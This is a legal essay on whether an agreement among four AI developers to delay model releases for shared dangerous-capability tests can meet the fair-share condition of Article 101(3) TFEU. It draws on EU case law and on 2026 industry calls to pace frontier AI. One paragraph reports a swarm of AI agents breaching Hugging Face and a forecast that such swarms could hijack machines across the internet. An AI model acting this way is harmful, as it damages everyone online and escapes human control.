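# Fair share for consumers under Article 101(3) TFEU when AI safety benefits reach society at large

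## The exemption rule and the difficulty AI safety agreements pose for it

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule on agreements between companies. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts some of them, because their benefits can be large enough to justify allowing them. One condition of the exemption is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

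Whether consumers receive a fair share usually depends on price and quality. If two manufacturers share a factory and their costs fall, for example, a competition authority asks whether buyers receive any of the saving. An agreement between AI developers to make their products safer fits this pattern poorly. The people and businesses that buy AI services pay higher prices or wait longer for releases, while much of the benefit goes to people who have never bought them.

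### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between "undertakings" that may affect trade between member states and that have as their "object or effect" a restriction of competition within the EU. An undertaking is anyone who offers goods or services on a market. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined how fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies might breach this rule. They describe a broad rule that covers gentlemen's agreements and agreements that the parties never carry out. A non-profit organisation can be an undertaking, and an American or Chinese company falls under the rule if it has customers in the EU. Fines run up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private damages claims can be far larger.

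An agreement restricts competition "by object" when its terms are so plainly harmful to competition that nobody has to prove any effect on the market. Hua and Belfield include limits on output and payments to a competitor to delay a launch among these restrictions. An AI safety agreement to hold back new products is close to both. The parties can still claim the exemption in theory, but the argument tends to be difficult.

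An AI safety agreement may also fall outside Article 101(1). In *Wouters* (2002) the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule of the Dutch bar fell outside the prohibition because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. Hua and Belfield mention this as a possible route for AI companies, but note that the rule in *Wouters* had a public-law character. A private pact between four companies lacks that character, so it is safer to assume that it needs the exemption.

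Under Article 101(3) an agreement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It helps to improve the way goods are made or distributed, or it advances technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving those aims.
4. It does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

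The four conditions are cumulative, so an agreement that fails any one of them does not qualify for the exemption. Even an enormous gain in safety cannot make up for failing the second, the fair-share condition (which lawyers also call "pass-on"). The companies bear the burden of proof, and the Court expects "convincing arguments and evidence" from them.

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how authorities enforce Article 101, ended that system. Companies now assess their own agreements and learn whether they were right only if an authority or court later examines the agreement. Hua and Belfield point out that this uncertainty could deter companies from cooperating even if no investigation followed. The Commission is currently revising the regulation, partly to keep up with the digitalisation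 of the economy.

### Four developers and a two-month delay

Four leading AI developers that compete to sell access to their models in the EU might agree not to release any new model until it passes a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The tests might check, for instance, whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or can break into a computer network without human guidance. Running the tests and fixing the problems they uncover would delay each release by about two months. The developers would remain free to set their own prices, choose their own features and pursue their own research.

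This is a safety agreement, meaning that competing AI developers restrict competition between themselves to reduce risks from AI. They mainly restrict the race to release first. Without the agreement, a developer that finished early could sell early, and the other three would have to hurry or cut their prices.

The delay harms customers. A software company waits two months for a better coding model. A home subscriber keeps the old version, perhaps at a higher price than if a stronger rival product had already come out. EU competition law treats all such buyers as consumers, including businesses and indirect customers. These consumers, here called users, make up the demand side of the relevant market, which is the set of products that customers treat as substitutes in the area where competition is restricted. The developers also lose revenue, but this has no bearing on the fair-share condition.

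The gain is a lower chance of serious harm, and it goes to a much larger group, which includes users but also a pensioner in Porto who has never opened a chatbot, a farmer in Kenya, and a child who will be born in 2040. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants and the world more than eight billion, so if the tests prevent a global catastrophe, most of the beneficiaries will not be EU customers, even if everyone in the EU buys AI services. Any benefit people receive other than as customers is an out-of-market benefit, because it arises outside the market in which competition is restricted.

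### Why the market supplies too little of this safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who is not party to it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave an example in a September 2026 essay, as reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He pointed to a swarm of AI agents that had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and wrote that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast may be wrong, but if this happened, the losses would fall on anyone with an internet connection, and neither the developer nor its customers would have paid for that risk through the subscription price.

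Protection against risks like this is also a public good, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. A sea dike is the textbook example because it protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute. Each household therefore has a reason to let its neighbours pay, and voluntary contributions tend to produce a dike that is too low.

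The same thing happens to a developer that adopts the tests alone. It loses two months of sales to three rivals that did not wait, and the danger hardly falls because the rivals' untested models are already on the market. Customers could in principle reward its caution, but a customer who switches to it bears the full inconvenience of the wait and gains almost no safety, since one purchase barely changes how dangerous AI is. Hua and Belfield describe the result as "harmful race dynamics", in which every company has a strong incentive to trade safety for speed because the first to build very advanced AI could gain so much power and wealth.

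They also acknowledge that AI companies compete on responsible development, and that a company that falls short can suffer commercially, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data showed. Competition probably does a decent job of preventing harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, such as a model leaking their files. It does much less to prevent harm to strangers, and least to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because buyers have no record that would help them tell a careful developer from a lucky one.

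If all four developers wait together, none of them loses customers to the other three, which removes much of the disadvantage of being cautious. But the agreement does nothing to direct the benefit to the users harmed by the delay. In a hypothetical group of a hundred people, thirty are users. The delay costs each user €20, and the reduction in risk is worth €10 to each of the hundred people.

| | 30 users | 70 others | All 100 |
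|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | €600 | €0 | €600 |
| Value of the lower risk | €300 | €700 | €1,000 |
| Net result | −€300 | +€700 | +€400 |

The hundred people are €400 better off overall, but the thirty users are together €300 worse off. If only the users' own gains count towards a fair share, and the users must at least break even, the agreement fails the second condition. It passes if the €700 gained by the other seventy people also counts. The problem would not arise if each user valued the lower risk at €25, because the users would then come out ahead on their own gains alone.

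The usual worry about pass-on is that companies that cut their costs may keep the savings. Competition forces them to share, so Hua and Belfield tie pass-on to the amount of competition left in the market. But four AI developers cannot keep a lower risk of catastrophe to themselves. The benefit reaches their users and everybody else alike, without any competitive pressure. Evidence that the developers still compete fiercely on price therefore does little to close the €300 gap, though such evidence would help a great deal in the case of the shared factory.

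### What Hua and Belfield made of the fair-share condition

Hua and Belfield write that efficiency gains must reach customers and that "the ethical or safety improvements should outweigh any negative consumer effects", by which they mean higher prices or lower output. This reading helps the four developers, because safety can then count as a benefit even though nobody receives it in money, and an authority can weigh it against a price rise.

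The formula does not settle whose safety counts. Earlier, the article defines consumer welfare as gains for consumers "as opposed to society at large", which would count the €300 and exclude the €700. A footnote there adds that concerns about sustainability, among others, increasingly challenge the focus on consumers. The article was written two years before the Commission adopted its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which accept that some collective benefits to wider society can count, on conditions that an AI safety agreement may or may not meet. The 2021 formula is a sensible starting point, but it cannot decide a case like that of the four developers.

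### The calls for coordination in September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies began publicly asking for permission to coordinate. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow, but not stop, improving its models, so that developers would have enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He asked the US government either to mediate safety talks between competitors or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for them. In July, more than a thousand people working at AI labs had asked for a pacing mechanism. Constantin observed that Amodei's essay did not mention Europe.

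Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied within a day that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, her report on the reply, Constantin (2026) explained the difficulty in Europe. The Commission cannot grant a waiver, because individual exemptions ended in 2004, and the only soft safe harbour it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies that want to do in Europe what Amodei proposed in Washington must therefore rely on their own lawyers' reading of Article 101(3).

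Political support in Europe came quickly. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She also said that the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities can help them (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, 2026). Six days later, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). None of these statements amounts to an exemption or makes an agreement to pace development lawful.

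Teresa Ribera, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of competition policy, took a different line in a speech on AI at Fordham's annual conference in New York on 17 September. The extract that the Commission published concerns dominant companies and does not mention safety agreements. Ribera described antitrust enforcement as the "first line of defence in keeping markets open", conceded that it sometimes comes late in digital markets, and said that a key focus of her mandate was stopping large technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI. But according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's antitrust chief believes that competition in AI reduces risk. An official who holds that view will doubt that an agreement to compete less produces any safety benefit to share.

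American officials have also been wary. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. This suspicion is old in competition law, and it is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down together may also be protecting their position. Some lawyers think the companies need less help than they claim. Miller argued in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

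### The conditions taken as met

An authority examining the four developers' agreement could challenge it on the other three conditions as well as on fair share. Under the first condition, it would want proof that the tests reduce risk, by how much and how soon. Under the third, it would ask why each developer could not test alone. That question is harder to answer because, since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and mitigate systemic risks. The developers would have to explain what a common pass mark and a shared commitment to wait add to the duties each already has. Under the fourth condition, the authority would look at how much competition would remain, both among the four and from developers outside the agreement.

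The analysis from here on assumes that the developers have shown that the agreement produces a real benefit, that every restriction in it is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. It also assumes that they can prove how far the tests reduce the risk. In practice, that proof might be the hardest part of the case, since it requires quantifying the chance of an event that has never occurred.

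## Who counts as a consumer and what makes a share fair

In the hypothetical group of a hundred people, thirty users of AI services were €300 worse off, while the other seventy people gained €700. Whether the four developers' agreement meets the fair-share condition depends on which of the hundred are consumers and how much consumers must receive. The Treaty doesn't define "consumers" or "fair share", so the answers come from the Commission's guidance and Court of Justice judgments.

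### Customers and the people who buy from them

Article 101(3) uses "consumers" more widely than everyday English, in which a consumer is a private person who buys things for personal use. In the European Union's English text, an exempt agreement must allow "consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit". The French text, in the European Union's *Article 101 et 102 du TFUE* (2008), instead has "utilisateurs", meaning users. The two versions carry equal legal weight, but the French word is the better guide to how the rule works because it more naturally covers businesses, such as a carmaker that uses steel.

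In its 2004 guidance on the exemption, the Commission defined consumers as all direct or indirect users of the products that the agreement covers, including manufacturers that use them as an input, wholesalers, retailers and private individuals. It then restated this definition as the customers of the parties and subsequent purchasers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), the Horizontal Guidelines for agreements between competitors, repeat the shorter version.

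The two formulas cover the same people if everyone who uses a product has bought it or something made with it, which is nearly always true of steel but often not true of AI.

The easiest case is a firm that buys access to a model, such as a software company that pays a developer each time its programs call the model. The company is a direct customer that uses the model as an input. It is a consumer whatever its size, and its losses from the delay count.

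The firm's own customers are consumers too. A dentist who pays for booking software that runs on the model is a subsequent purchaser, even if she doesn't know the software uses it. The Commission set no limit on the length of this chain. The link to the model probably becomes too weak to matter around the point where the dentist's patients buy fillings, but nobody can say exactly where. If the chain has no end, it reaches almost everyone who buys anything. The four developers might welcome this, because the safety gain to each additional consumer would count, but so would any loss from the delay that reaches that consumer. An authority would have to avoid counting the same loss twice, once for the software company and again for the dentist who pays the company's higher price.

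Someone on a free chatbot plan should count as a consumer, even though "subsequent purchasers" fits badly for a person who buys nothing. Free users use the product directly, have an account with the developer, and wait for the better model like everyone else. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), a dispute over who may organise football competitions, the Court of Justice of the European Union listed television viewers among the consumers without asking whether they pay to watch. If free users were left out, developers could also agree to make all their free plans worse without harming anyone who counts as a consumer.

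A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans is harder to classify. The hospital is clearly a consumer, and so is a patient at a private clinic, who buys a diagnosis that the AI helped to produce. A patient in a public hospital may pay nothing, because the state or an insurer pays. He is still an indirect user in the ordinary sense, since the hospital runs the software for his benefit, and the argument about free plans also applies to him. He probably counts as a consumer, though less certainly than the others. His stake can be larger than anyone else's, because a two-month wait for a model that reads scans better could mean he misses an early diagnosis.

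The pensioner in Porto who has never opened a chatbot is not a consumer under either formula. Her gain in safety can count only if the law also credits benefits to citizens who are not customers. A job applicant whom an employer's AI tool rejects is in the same position, because the employer uses the tool and the applicant receives no service. This group may be smaller than it seems. If the pensioner's bank uses one of the four developers' models to check her payments for fraud, she is buying a service made with AI and may be a consumer.

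### Full compensation

The European Commission measures consumers' share against their loss, not against the total gain. Under its 2004 guidance, the benefits must at least make up for any actual or likely harm that the restriction causes to consumers in the relevant market. The Commission repeated this standard in 2023, saying that consumers must be "at least compensated for the restrictive effects of the agreement".

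The agreement in the example fails because the delay costs the thirty users €600 and they receive only €300 of the €1,000 safety benefit, even though that 30% share matches their share of the group. If the delay cost each of them only €5, the same €300 would be more than enough. This would be true even if the seventy others gained ten times as much, because the Commission does not require consumers to receive any particular fraction of the total, or a part of every separate gain.

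Better quality can compensate consumers for a higher price. In the Commission's example, two tyre manufacturers cooperate and bring a much safer tyre to market three years early, but the agreement also gives them enough market power to raise prices by 5%. The Commission thinks buyers are probably better off overall. The four AI developers' customers get a worse deal, because the safer models reach them later and perhaps at a higher price as well. Nothing in the guidance prevents safety from outweighing a delay, but the added safety must be worth enough to users to make up for everything they lose. The Commission admits that such comparisons require a value judgment, and it expects companies to supply estimates and data only as far as they reasonably can.

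### The sliding scale

The 2004 guidance also applies a sliding scale, under which a greater restriction of competition requires greater gains and greater pass-on to consumers. If an agreement restricts competition only slightly and produces substantial gains, the Commission normally sees no need to examine pass-on in detail. An agreement that restricts competition heavily for minor savings is very unlikely to meet the condition. The Commission calls for careful analysis when both the restriction and the benefit are substantial, as they would be in a successful AI safety agreement.

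Some of this follows from the requirement of full compensation, since a longer delay that costs users more must bring them a greater safety benefit. If a two-month delay costs each user €20, a one-month delay might cost €10, and €10 worth of safety would exactly make up for it. A six-month delay might cost €60 and would need €60 worth of safety.

The scale also reflects the worry that companies may keep their savings, so the Commission normally looks for extraordinarily large cost savings when an agreement greatly reduces competitive pressure. That worry hardly applies to a lower risk of catastrophe. But the Commission also regards competition as an important long-term driver of innovation, and expects consumers to suffer more in the long run the more an agreement weakens competition. This concern does apply to the four developers. If they use each model to help build the next, a two-month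 delay now could also delay later releases, making the users' loss larger than the first two months suggest.

### Some consumers may lose

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006) concerned a plan by Spanish lenders to pool information about their borrowers, such as missed payments, bankruptcies and outstanding debts, in a register run by the company Asnef-Equifax. In 1999 the Spanish competition tribunal authorised the register for five years, on condition that it was open to every financial institution for a fee and did not disclose which lender had made which loan. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, had the authorisation annulled. On appeal, Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, in essence, whether the register could qualify for the exemption even if some consumers did not benefit.

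Some borrowers probably would not benefit from the register. A lender that cannot tell careful borrowers from risky ones charges all of them for the risk. With the register, it can offer careful borrowers a lower rate, and charge risky ones more or turn them away. The Court accepted that some applicants might lose out, but held that their losses did not in themselves defeat the fair-share condition. The overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets must be favourable, but not every consumer has to benefit. The Court saw several possible benefits to set against the losses, including fewer people with too much debt and more credit overall.

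The Court doubted that such a register would restrict competition in a market with many lenders, so it discussed the exemption only in case the Spanish court found otherwise. But it included its answer on fair share in the formal ruling, and the Commission had already taken the same position in its 2004 guidance.

For the four developers, the ruling means that an average loss of €20 per user can hide large differences between users. Suppose that five of the thirty users are software businesses that planned their own launches around the new model and lose €100 each. The other twenty-five are home subscribers who barely notice the wait and lose €4 each. The total loss is still €600, and the average is still €20.

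| | 5 software businesses | 25 home subscribers | All 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | €500 | €100 | €600 |
| Net result if the lower risk is worth €10 to each user | −€450 | +€150 | −€300 |
| Net result if it is worth €25 to each user | −€375 | +€525 | +€150 |

If the gain is €10 each, the agreement fails even though twenty-five of the thirty users benefit, because the test under *Asnef-Equifax* is the overall effect, not the number of users who gain. If the gain is €25 each, the agreement passes, even though every software business is €75 worse off.

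Because businesses count as consumers, a few of them with large losses can outweigh many households with small gains. It may also be wrong to assign a business the same safety benefit as a person. A company cannot die in a pandemic, so what it would pay for lower risk depends on other benefits, such as fewer attacks on its own computers, and could be far more or far less than €25.

### Categories of users in *European Superleague*

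The wording in *European Superleague* is harder to reconcile with an overall sum. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required their approval for any new competition between clubs and threatened clubs and players that joined an unapproved one with sanctions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that these rules restricted competition by object, because FIFA and UEFA had no transparent and objective criteria for giving approval. It left the national court to decide whether the rules could be exempt. It also confirmed that the *Wouters* exception is not available for restrictions by object. An AI safety agreement that counts as a restriction by object could therefore be allowed only under the Article 101(3) exemption.

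For consumers to receive a fair share, the Court required the gains to have a positive impact on "all users", whether traders, intermediate consumers or end consumers. The Court added that where conduct restricts competition by object and affects different categories of users, the national court must determine whether, and to what extent, the conduct has a favourable impact on each category. In football, these categories included national associations, professional and amateur clubs, players, young players, spectators and television viewers.

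On a strict reading, one category's gain cannot make up for another's loss. The four developers would then fail even if the lower risk is worth €25 to each user, because the software businesses as a category would lose €375. To pass, the developers would have to show that the lower risk is worth more than €100 to the average software business. This reading would give the users who depend most on fast releases something close to a veto over any delay.

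The Court probably did not mean to go that far. It cited *Asnef-Equifax* in support of its requirement and gave no sign of departing from it. The risky borrowers in that case were also a recognisable group, and the Court accepted that some of them could lose. If every set of losers counted as a separate category, the earlier ruling could never apply. The Court had also noted in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014) that groups of consumers need not gain equally.

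Still, the Court wrote in *European Superleague* that the profit for each category of user must be proven "real and concrete". Offsetting gains and losses therefore seems safe within a category but risky between categories. It is unclear whether the software businesses and the home subscribers belong to the same category. A football club and a television viewer have quite different relationships to the sport, whereas a software business and a home subscriber both buy the use of the same model. But they buy it through different products at different prices, and an authority could reasonably put them in separate categories. Since an agreement to hold back new models may well restrict competition by object, the four developers would be wise to prepare evidence of a real gain for each group.

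The judgment may also broaden who counts as a user. FIFA and UEFA sell the media rights to their competitions centrally, and they argued that much of the money goes to amateur clubs, women's football and young players, and ultimately benefits "all EU citizens involved in amateur football". Many of these people buy nothing from FIFA or UEFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless found the argument convincing at first sight, and told the national court to check it against the evidence, particularly the accounts. This makes it hard to insist that a user must be a purchaser, which helps the free chatbot user and the public patient. It helps the pensioner in Porto less, because the Court relied on links within football, where clubs depend on one another and small clubs train players who later join bigger ones, and she has no comparable link to the AI industry.

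### A looser reading of "fair"

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court, which, as the Commission stated in 2023, is free to interpret Article 101 differently. There is a case for doing so, because the French text reserves "une partie équitable du profit" for users, and the Court used the English phrase "an equitable part of the profit" in *European Superleague*. An equitable part of a gain is not obviously the same as full compensation for a loss.

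On this looser reading, the fair-share condition prevents the parties from keeping the whole benefit but does not require users to break even. The first condition already covers the comparison of total gains with total harm, and the Court said in *European Superleague*, when discussing that condition, that the gains must compensate for the disadvantages to competition. Requiring full compensation again under the second condition, for users alone, would then go beyond the Treaty's wording. If the first condition is met, the users' €300 out of €1,000 could be an equitable part, since each user gains as much safety as everyone else.

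BEUC (2022), the European consumer organisation, saw room for a "nuanced interpretation" of fair share when it commented on the draft of the 2023 Guidelines. This is a notable concession from a consumer body, but BEUC did not say that users may end up worse off. It also wanted the Commission to keep its strict approach to indispensability and to the survival of competition, especially on price.

The looser reading is hard to reconcile with the case law. In *Asnef-Equifax* the Court of Justice of the European Union required the overall effect on consumers to be favourable, and an agreement that leaves them €300 worse off fails that requirement. If anything, "favourable" is slightly stricter than the Commission's test, which a neutral result would satisfy. Defenders of the looser reading can reply that in *European Superleague* the Court first asked whether the efficiency gains have a positive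 impact on users, and €10 worth of extra safety is positive. But the Court then asked whether the conduct itself has a favourable impact, which means the cost of the delay must also be counted.

The looser reading also has no natural minimum. If 30% of the benefit is equitable, 10% might be too, and companies that have to assess their own agreements could not tell how small a share is enough. Full compensation at least gives them a target, the point at which consumers break even. The four developers could argue for the looser reading in court, but they should not sign an agreement that depends on it.

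## The Mastercard judgment: must the benefit arise in the same market?

Requiring full compensation does not settle whether the benefits must arise in the same market. The thirty users' €300 of extra safety did not come from using AI services, since each of them would have received the same €10 after cancelling the subscription. If only benefits that arise in the market for AI services count, even that €300 is excluded. The judgments that come closest to settling the question concern the fees that banks charge one another for card payments.

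### Interchange fees

When a shopper pays €100 by card, her bank (the issuing bank) owes that money to the shop's bank (the acquiring bank). The issuing bank sends €99.10 and keeps the other 90 cents as an interchange fee. The acquiring bank takes 10 cents for its own services and pays the shop €99. These amounts are invented, but in the disputes that led to the UK Supreme Court's *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020), the interchange fee did typically make up some 90% of what shops, or merchants, paid to accept cards.

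Banks could negotiate the fee with each other, but in practice they used a default rate that the card scheme, Mastercard or Visa, set for all of them. Issuing banks could spend the income on cashback, air miles or cheaper cards, so cardholders could benefit from a high fee. Merchants bore the cost and, as the European Commission's *Antitrust* memo of September 2014 explained, recovered it from all their customers through their prices.

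Economists call such a system a two-sided market. *The Two Sides of the Cartes Bancaires Ruling* (Pradelles and Scordamaglia-Tousis, 2014) gives two reasons why payment cards qualify. A card payment needs both a cardholder and a merchant to agree to it. The card also becomes more useful to cardholders as more shops accept it, and more valuable to shops as more people carry it.

In 2007 the Commission decided that Mastercard's default fees for cross-border payments restricted competition because they set a minimum for the charges that merchants paid. It defined the relevant market as acquiring, where banks compete for merchants' business, and treated issuing, where they compete for cardholders, as a separate market. Mastercard had argued for a single market in which card schemes compete with cash and cheques to serve merchants and cardholders jointly. Under that definition, cardholder rewards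 such as air miles would have been benefits within the relevant market, and much of the later argument would have been unnecessary. The four AI developers cannot make this argument, because no plausible definition of the market for AI services includes the pensioner in Porto who buys none.

### The General Court's answer

Mastercard challenged the decision before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, arguing that the fees helped the whole system grow. The General Court accepted that merchants may gain when more people carry cards, but found that the risk of harm to them also rises with the number of cards, presumably because a shop can hardly refuse a card that most of its customers use. In May 2012 the court held that growth alone did not satisfy the first condition. Mastercard had to prove a sufficiently close link between the fees and advantages for merchants, and had not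 done so.

Mastercard also complained that the Commission had ignored the cardholders. The General Court replied in paragraph 228 of its judgment that, under settled law, advantages that count for the first condition may arise in any market that the agreement improves. But merchants are one of the two groups that use payment cards, so "the very existence of the second condition" meant that Mastercard had to prove appreciable objective advantages for them too. Without that proof, the advantages to cardholders did not change the outcome.

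This reasoning is slightly odd because the General Court used the second condition, a fair share for consumers, to explain why the fees failed the first, a real improvement in production or progress. The court was deciding only whether the fees met the first condition and, having found that they did not, never examined the others. Much of the later disagreement about *Mastercard* comes from this mixing of the two conditions.

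### Benefits in other markets before *Mastercard*

The General Court relied on two of its own earlier judgments for the settled law. *Compagnie Générale Maritime* (2002) concerned shipping lines that jointly fixed the price of carrying containers overland to and from ports. The General Court accepted that the advantages of an agreement may arise in any market on which it has beneficial effects, and even for "any service the quality or efficiency of which might be improved". On its face, this is broad enough to include the service of a power company that suffers fewer AI-assisted break-ins, even if the company buys nothing from an AI developer.

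In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2006), a drug company charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines meant for export than for medicines that stayed in Spain. This stopped traders from buying cheaply there and reselling in countries with higher prices. The company argued that the extra profit would pay for research. In paragraph 248, the General Court repeated that advantages may arise outside the relevant market. It also refused to exclude indirect benefits, a passage the English Court of Appeal later discussed in *Sainsburys v MasterCard; AAM v MasterCard; Sainsbury's v Visa* (2018). Any gain in efficiency counts if it is objective and appreciable and the companies prove it convincingly. The case fairly closely resembles AI safety, since some buyers pay more so that a much wider group can benefit later. But the broad language in *GlaxoSmithKline*, like that in the shipping case, concerned the first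 condition, and neither passage settles who must receive a fair share.

The Commission took a narrower view in paragraph 43 of its 2004 guidance on the exemption. It wrote that, because consumers must receive a fair share, an agreement's gains in a relevant market must in general outweigh its harm "within that same relevant market". It allowed an exception for related markets if substantially the same consumers suffer the harm and receive the gains.

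Paragraph 43 is worded more confidently than the case law behind it justifies. A footnote cites *Shaw* (2002), in which the General Court required the exemption analysis to use the same framework as the analysis of the restriction. That supports the Commission reasonably well. The footnote also cites *Publishers Association* (1995), in which the Court of Justice held it wrong to consider only the effects on national territory when the relevant market was wider. That case is an odd authority for excluding effects, because the Court wanted more of them taken into account.

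Scordamaglia-Tousis and Carrega give a better argument for the rule in *The Application of Article 101(3) in the Context of Multi-Sided Markets*. They imagine a research agreement between two manufacturers that improves trucks but raises the price of cars and slows their development. To approve it, the Commission would have to decide whether truck drivers matter more than car drivers. Under the rule, the Commission avoids this choice because it compares gains and losses for the same group of people. An authority reviewing the four developers' agreement would face a harder choice, because it would have to weigh a software company's lost sales against a stranger's chance of surviving a pandemic.

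In 2013 the Commission applied its exception to an agreement between four Star Alliance airlines, Air Canada, Continental, Lufthansa and United, to cooperate on transatlantic flights. The Commission was worried about competition on one route. According to Scordamaglia-Tousis and Carrega, it took account of benefits on connecting routes because many passengers on that route also used them. A traveller who pays more from Frankfurt to New York may recover some of the money on an onward flight to Chicago. The Commission closed the case by accepting commitments from the airlines, so no court reviewed this reasoning.

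The exception fits airline routes well because passengers buy tickets on both routes, and an authority can count how many do. AI users receive protection from catastrophe without buying it on another market. Because they receive the benefit, they are more like the Frankfurt traveller than like the merchants who paid for other people's air miles.

### What the Court of Justice decided

Mastercard and several banks, including Lloyds, appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lloyds argued that the General Court had looked only at merchants and ignored the system's two-sided nature. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2014, but its reasoning was more favourable to benefits in other markets than the result suggests.

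The court first held that, because the card system could operate without the default fees, only advantages that flowed from the fees themselves were relevant, not the convenience of paying by card. For the four developers, this means that only the safety their agreement adds can count, not the safety each would have achieved by testing alone.

The Court then held, in paragraphs 237 and 240, that an assessment of such a system under the first condition must in principle consider all the objective advantages of the measure, including those on "the separate but connected issuing market". A competition authority cannot limit its analysis to the relevant market when the two sides of the system interact.

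Paragraph 241 contains the most useful sentence for companies. If merchants had gained appreciably from the fees, but not enough to make up for the harm, large enough advantages on both sides, "taken together", could still have justified the fees. Cardholders' gains could then have made up the merchants' shortfall.

But under paragraph 242, if an agreement restricts competition on only one side of a two-sided system, advantages on the other side cannot justify it by themselves without proof of appreciable advantages in the relevant market. The Court added that this holds "in particular" where the consumers on the two markets are not substantially the same. Mastercard failed this test because the General Court had found no proven advantage for merchants.

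The words "in particular" are ambiguous. They may mean that an advantage in the relevant market is always necessary, and that this is only more obvious when the consumers are different. Or they may allow benefits elsewhere to suffice alone when the same people receive them, as on the airline routes. The Court did not have to choose between these readings because it considered merchants and cardholders to be different consumers.

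Nearly every cardholder is also a merchant's customer and pays part of the interchange fee through shop prices. As subsequent purchasers, cardholders are therefore also consumers on the merchants' side, yet the Court did not treat the two groups as substantially the same. A court that compares AI users with the people the tests protect may likewise look mainly at direct customers and give little weight to the pensioner's bank using a chatbot.

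Lastly, the Court explained in paragraph 248 that merchants had to benefit "as well as" cardholders, but not to the same extent.

### Three readings applied to one agreement

An example with larger numbers than that of the hundred people shows more clearly what difference these holdings make. Suppose that waiting for the tests costs the users of the four developers' models €100 million. The tests also make the models better products, for example by reducing leaks of customer files, and users value this improvement at €20 million. Outside the market, the lower risk of catastrophe is worth €500 million to society. This includes €60 million for the same users, who could be victims of a catastrophe like anyone else.

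The strictest reading applies the general rule of paragraph 43 without its exception and counts only what users gain in the market. A reading based on full compensation of users adds the €60 million, because it counts users' gains wherever they arise. The broadest reading applies paragraph 241 of *Mastercard* to fair share and treats society as the other side of the system. It counts everyone's gains, provided users gain appreciably in the market.

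| Reading | Benefit set against the €100 million loss | Result | Benefit if users gain nothing in the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market only | €20 million | Fails | €0 | Fails |
| Full compensation of users | €80 million | Fails | €60 million | Fails |
| Paragraph 241 | €520 million | Passes | €500 million | Fails |

The agreement is €20 million short under full compensation. Users receive €60 million (12%) of the outside benefit, and the agreement would pass if they received €80 million (16%). A modest change in how much AI users value their own safety could therefore decide the case.

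The agreement easily passes under paragraph 241 as long as it produces the €20 million gain in the market. Without that gain, the total benefit falls by less than 4%, from €520 million to €500 million, and is still five times the loss. But paragraph 242 then applies, and the agreement fails.

It is hard to find a convincing purpose for such a sharp threshold. It may be meant to prevent companies from making one group pay entirely for the benefit of another, but it does this badly, because the users in the example are still €20 million worse off when the agreement passes, even counting the safety they receive as members of society. The threshold also rewards developers for adding a minor improvement to a safety agreement so that users gain something in the market. The Court did not say how large an "appreciable" advantage must be. A gain of €20 million against a loss of €100 million may be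 enough, while a gain of €1 million probably is not.

### Whether society is a connected market

This reading of paragraph 241 assumes that society can take the place of the cardholders. A strong objection is that cardholders are customers of the same card scheme as merchants, and the Court referred to "the other group of consumers associated with that system". The pensioner in Porto is not a customer of the AI developers, and her safety from their models does not make those models more useful to a software company.

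The interaction between the two sides was also why the Court looked beyond the merchants. A fee that finances air miles may put more cards into circulation, which may bring merchants more sales. Judging the merchants' side alone could therefore misrepresent even the merchants' own position. By contrast, when a safety test protects a farmer in Kenya, his gain does not return to AI users as a better service. An AI developer that funds a free chatbot with advertising does run a two-sided market, but the other side is advertisers, not society.

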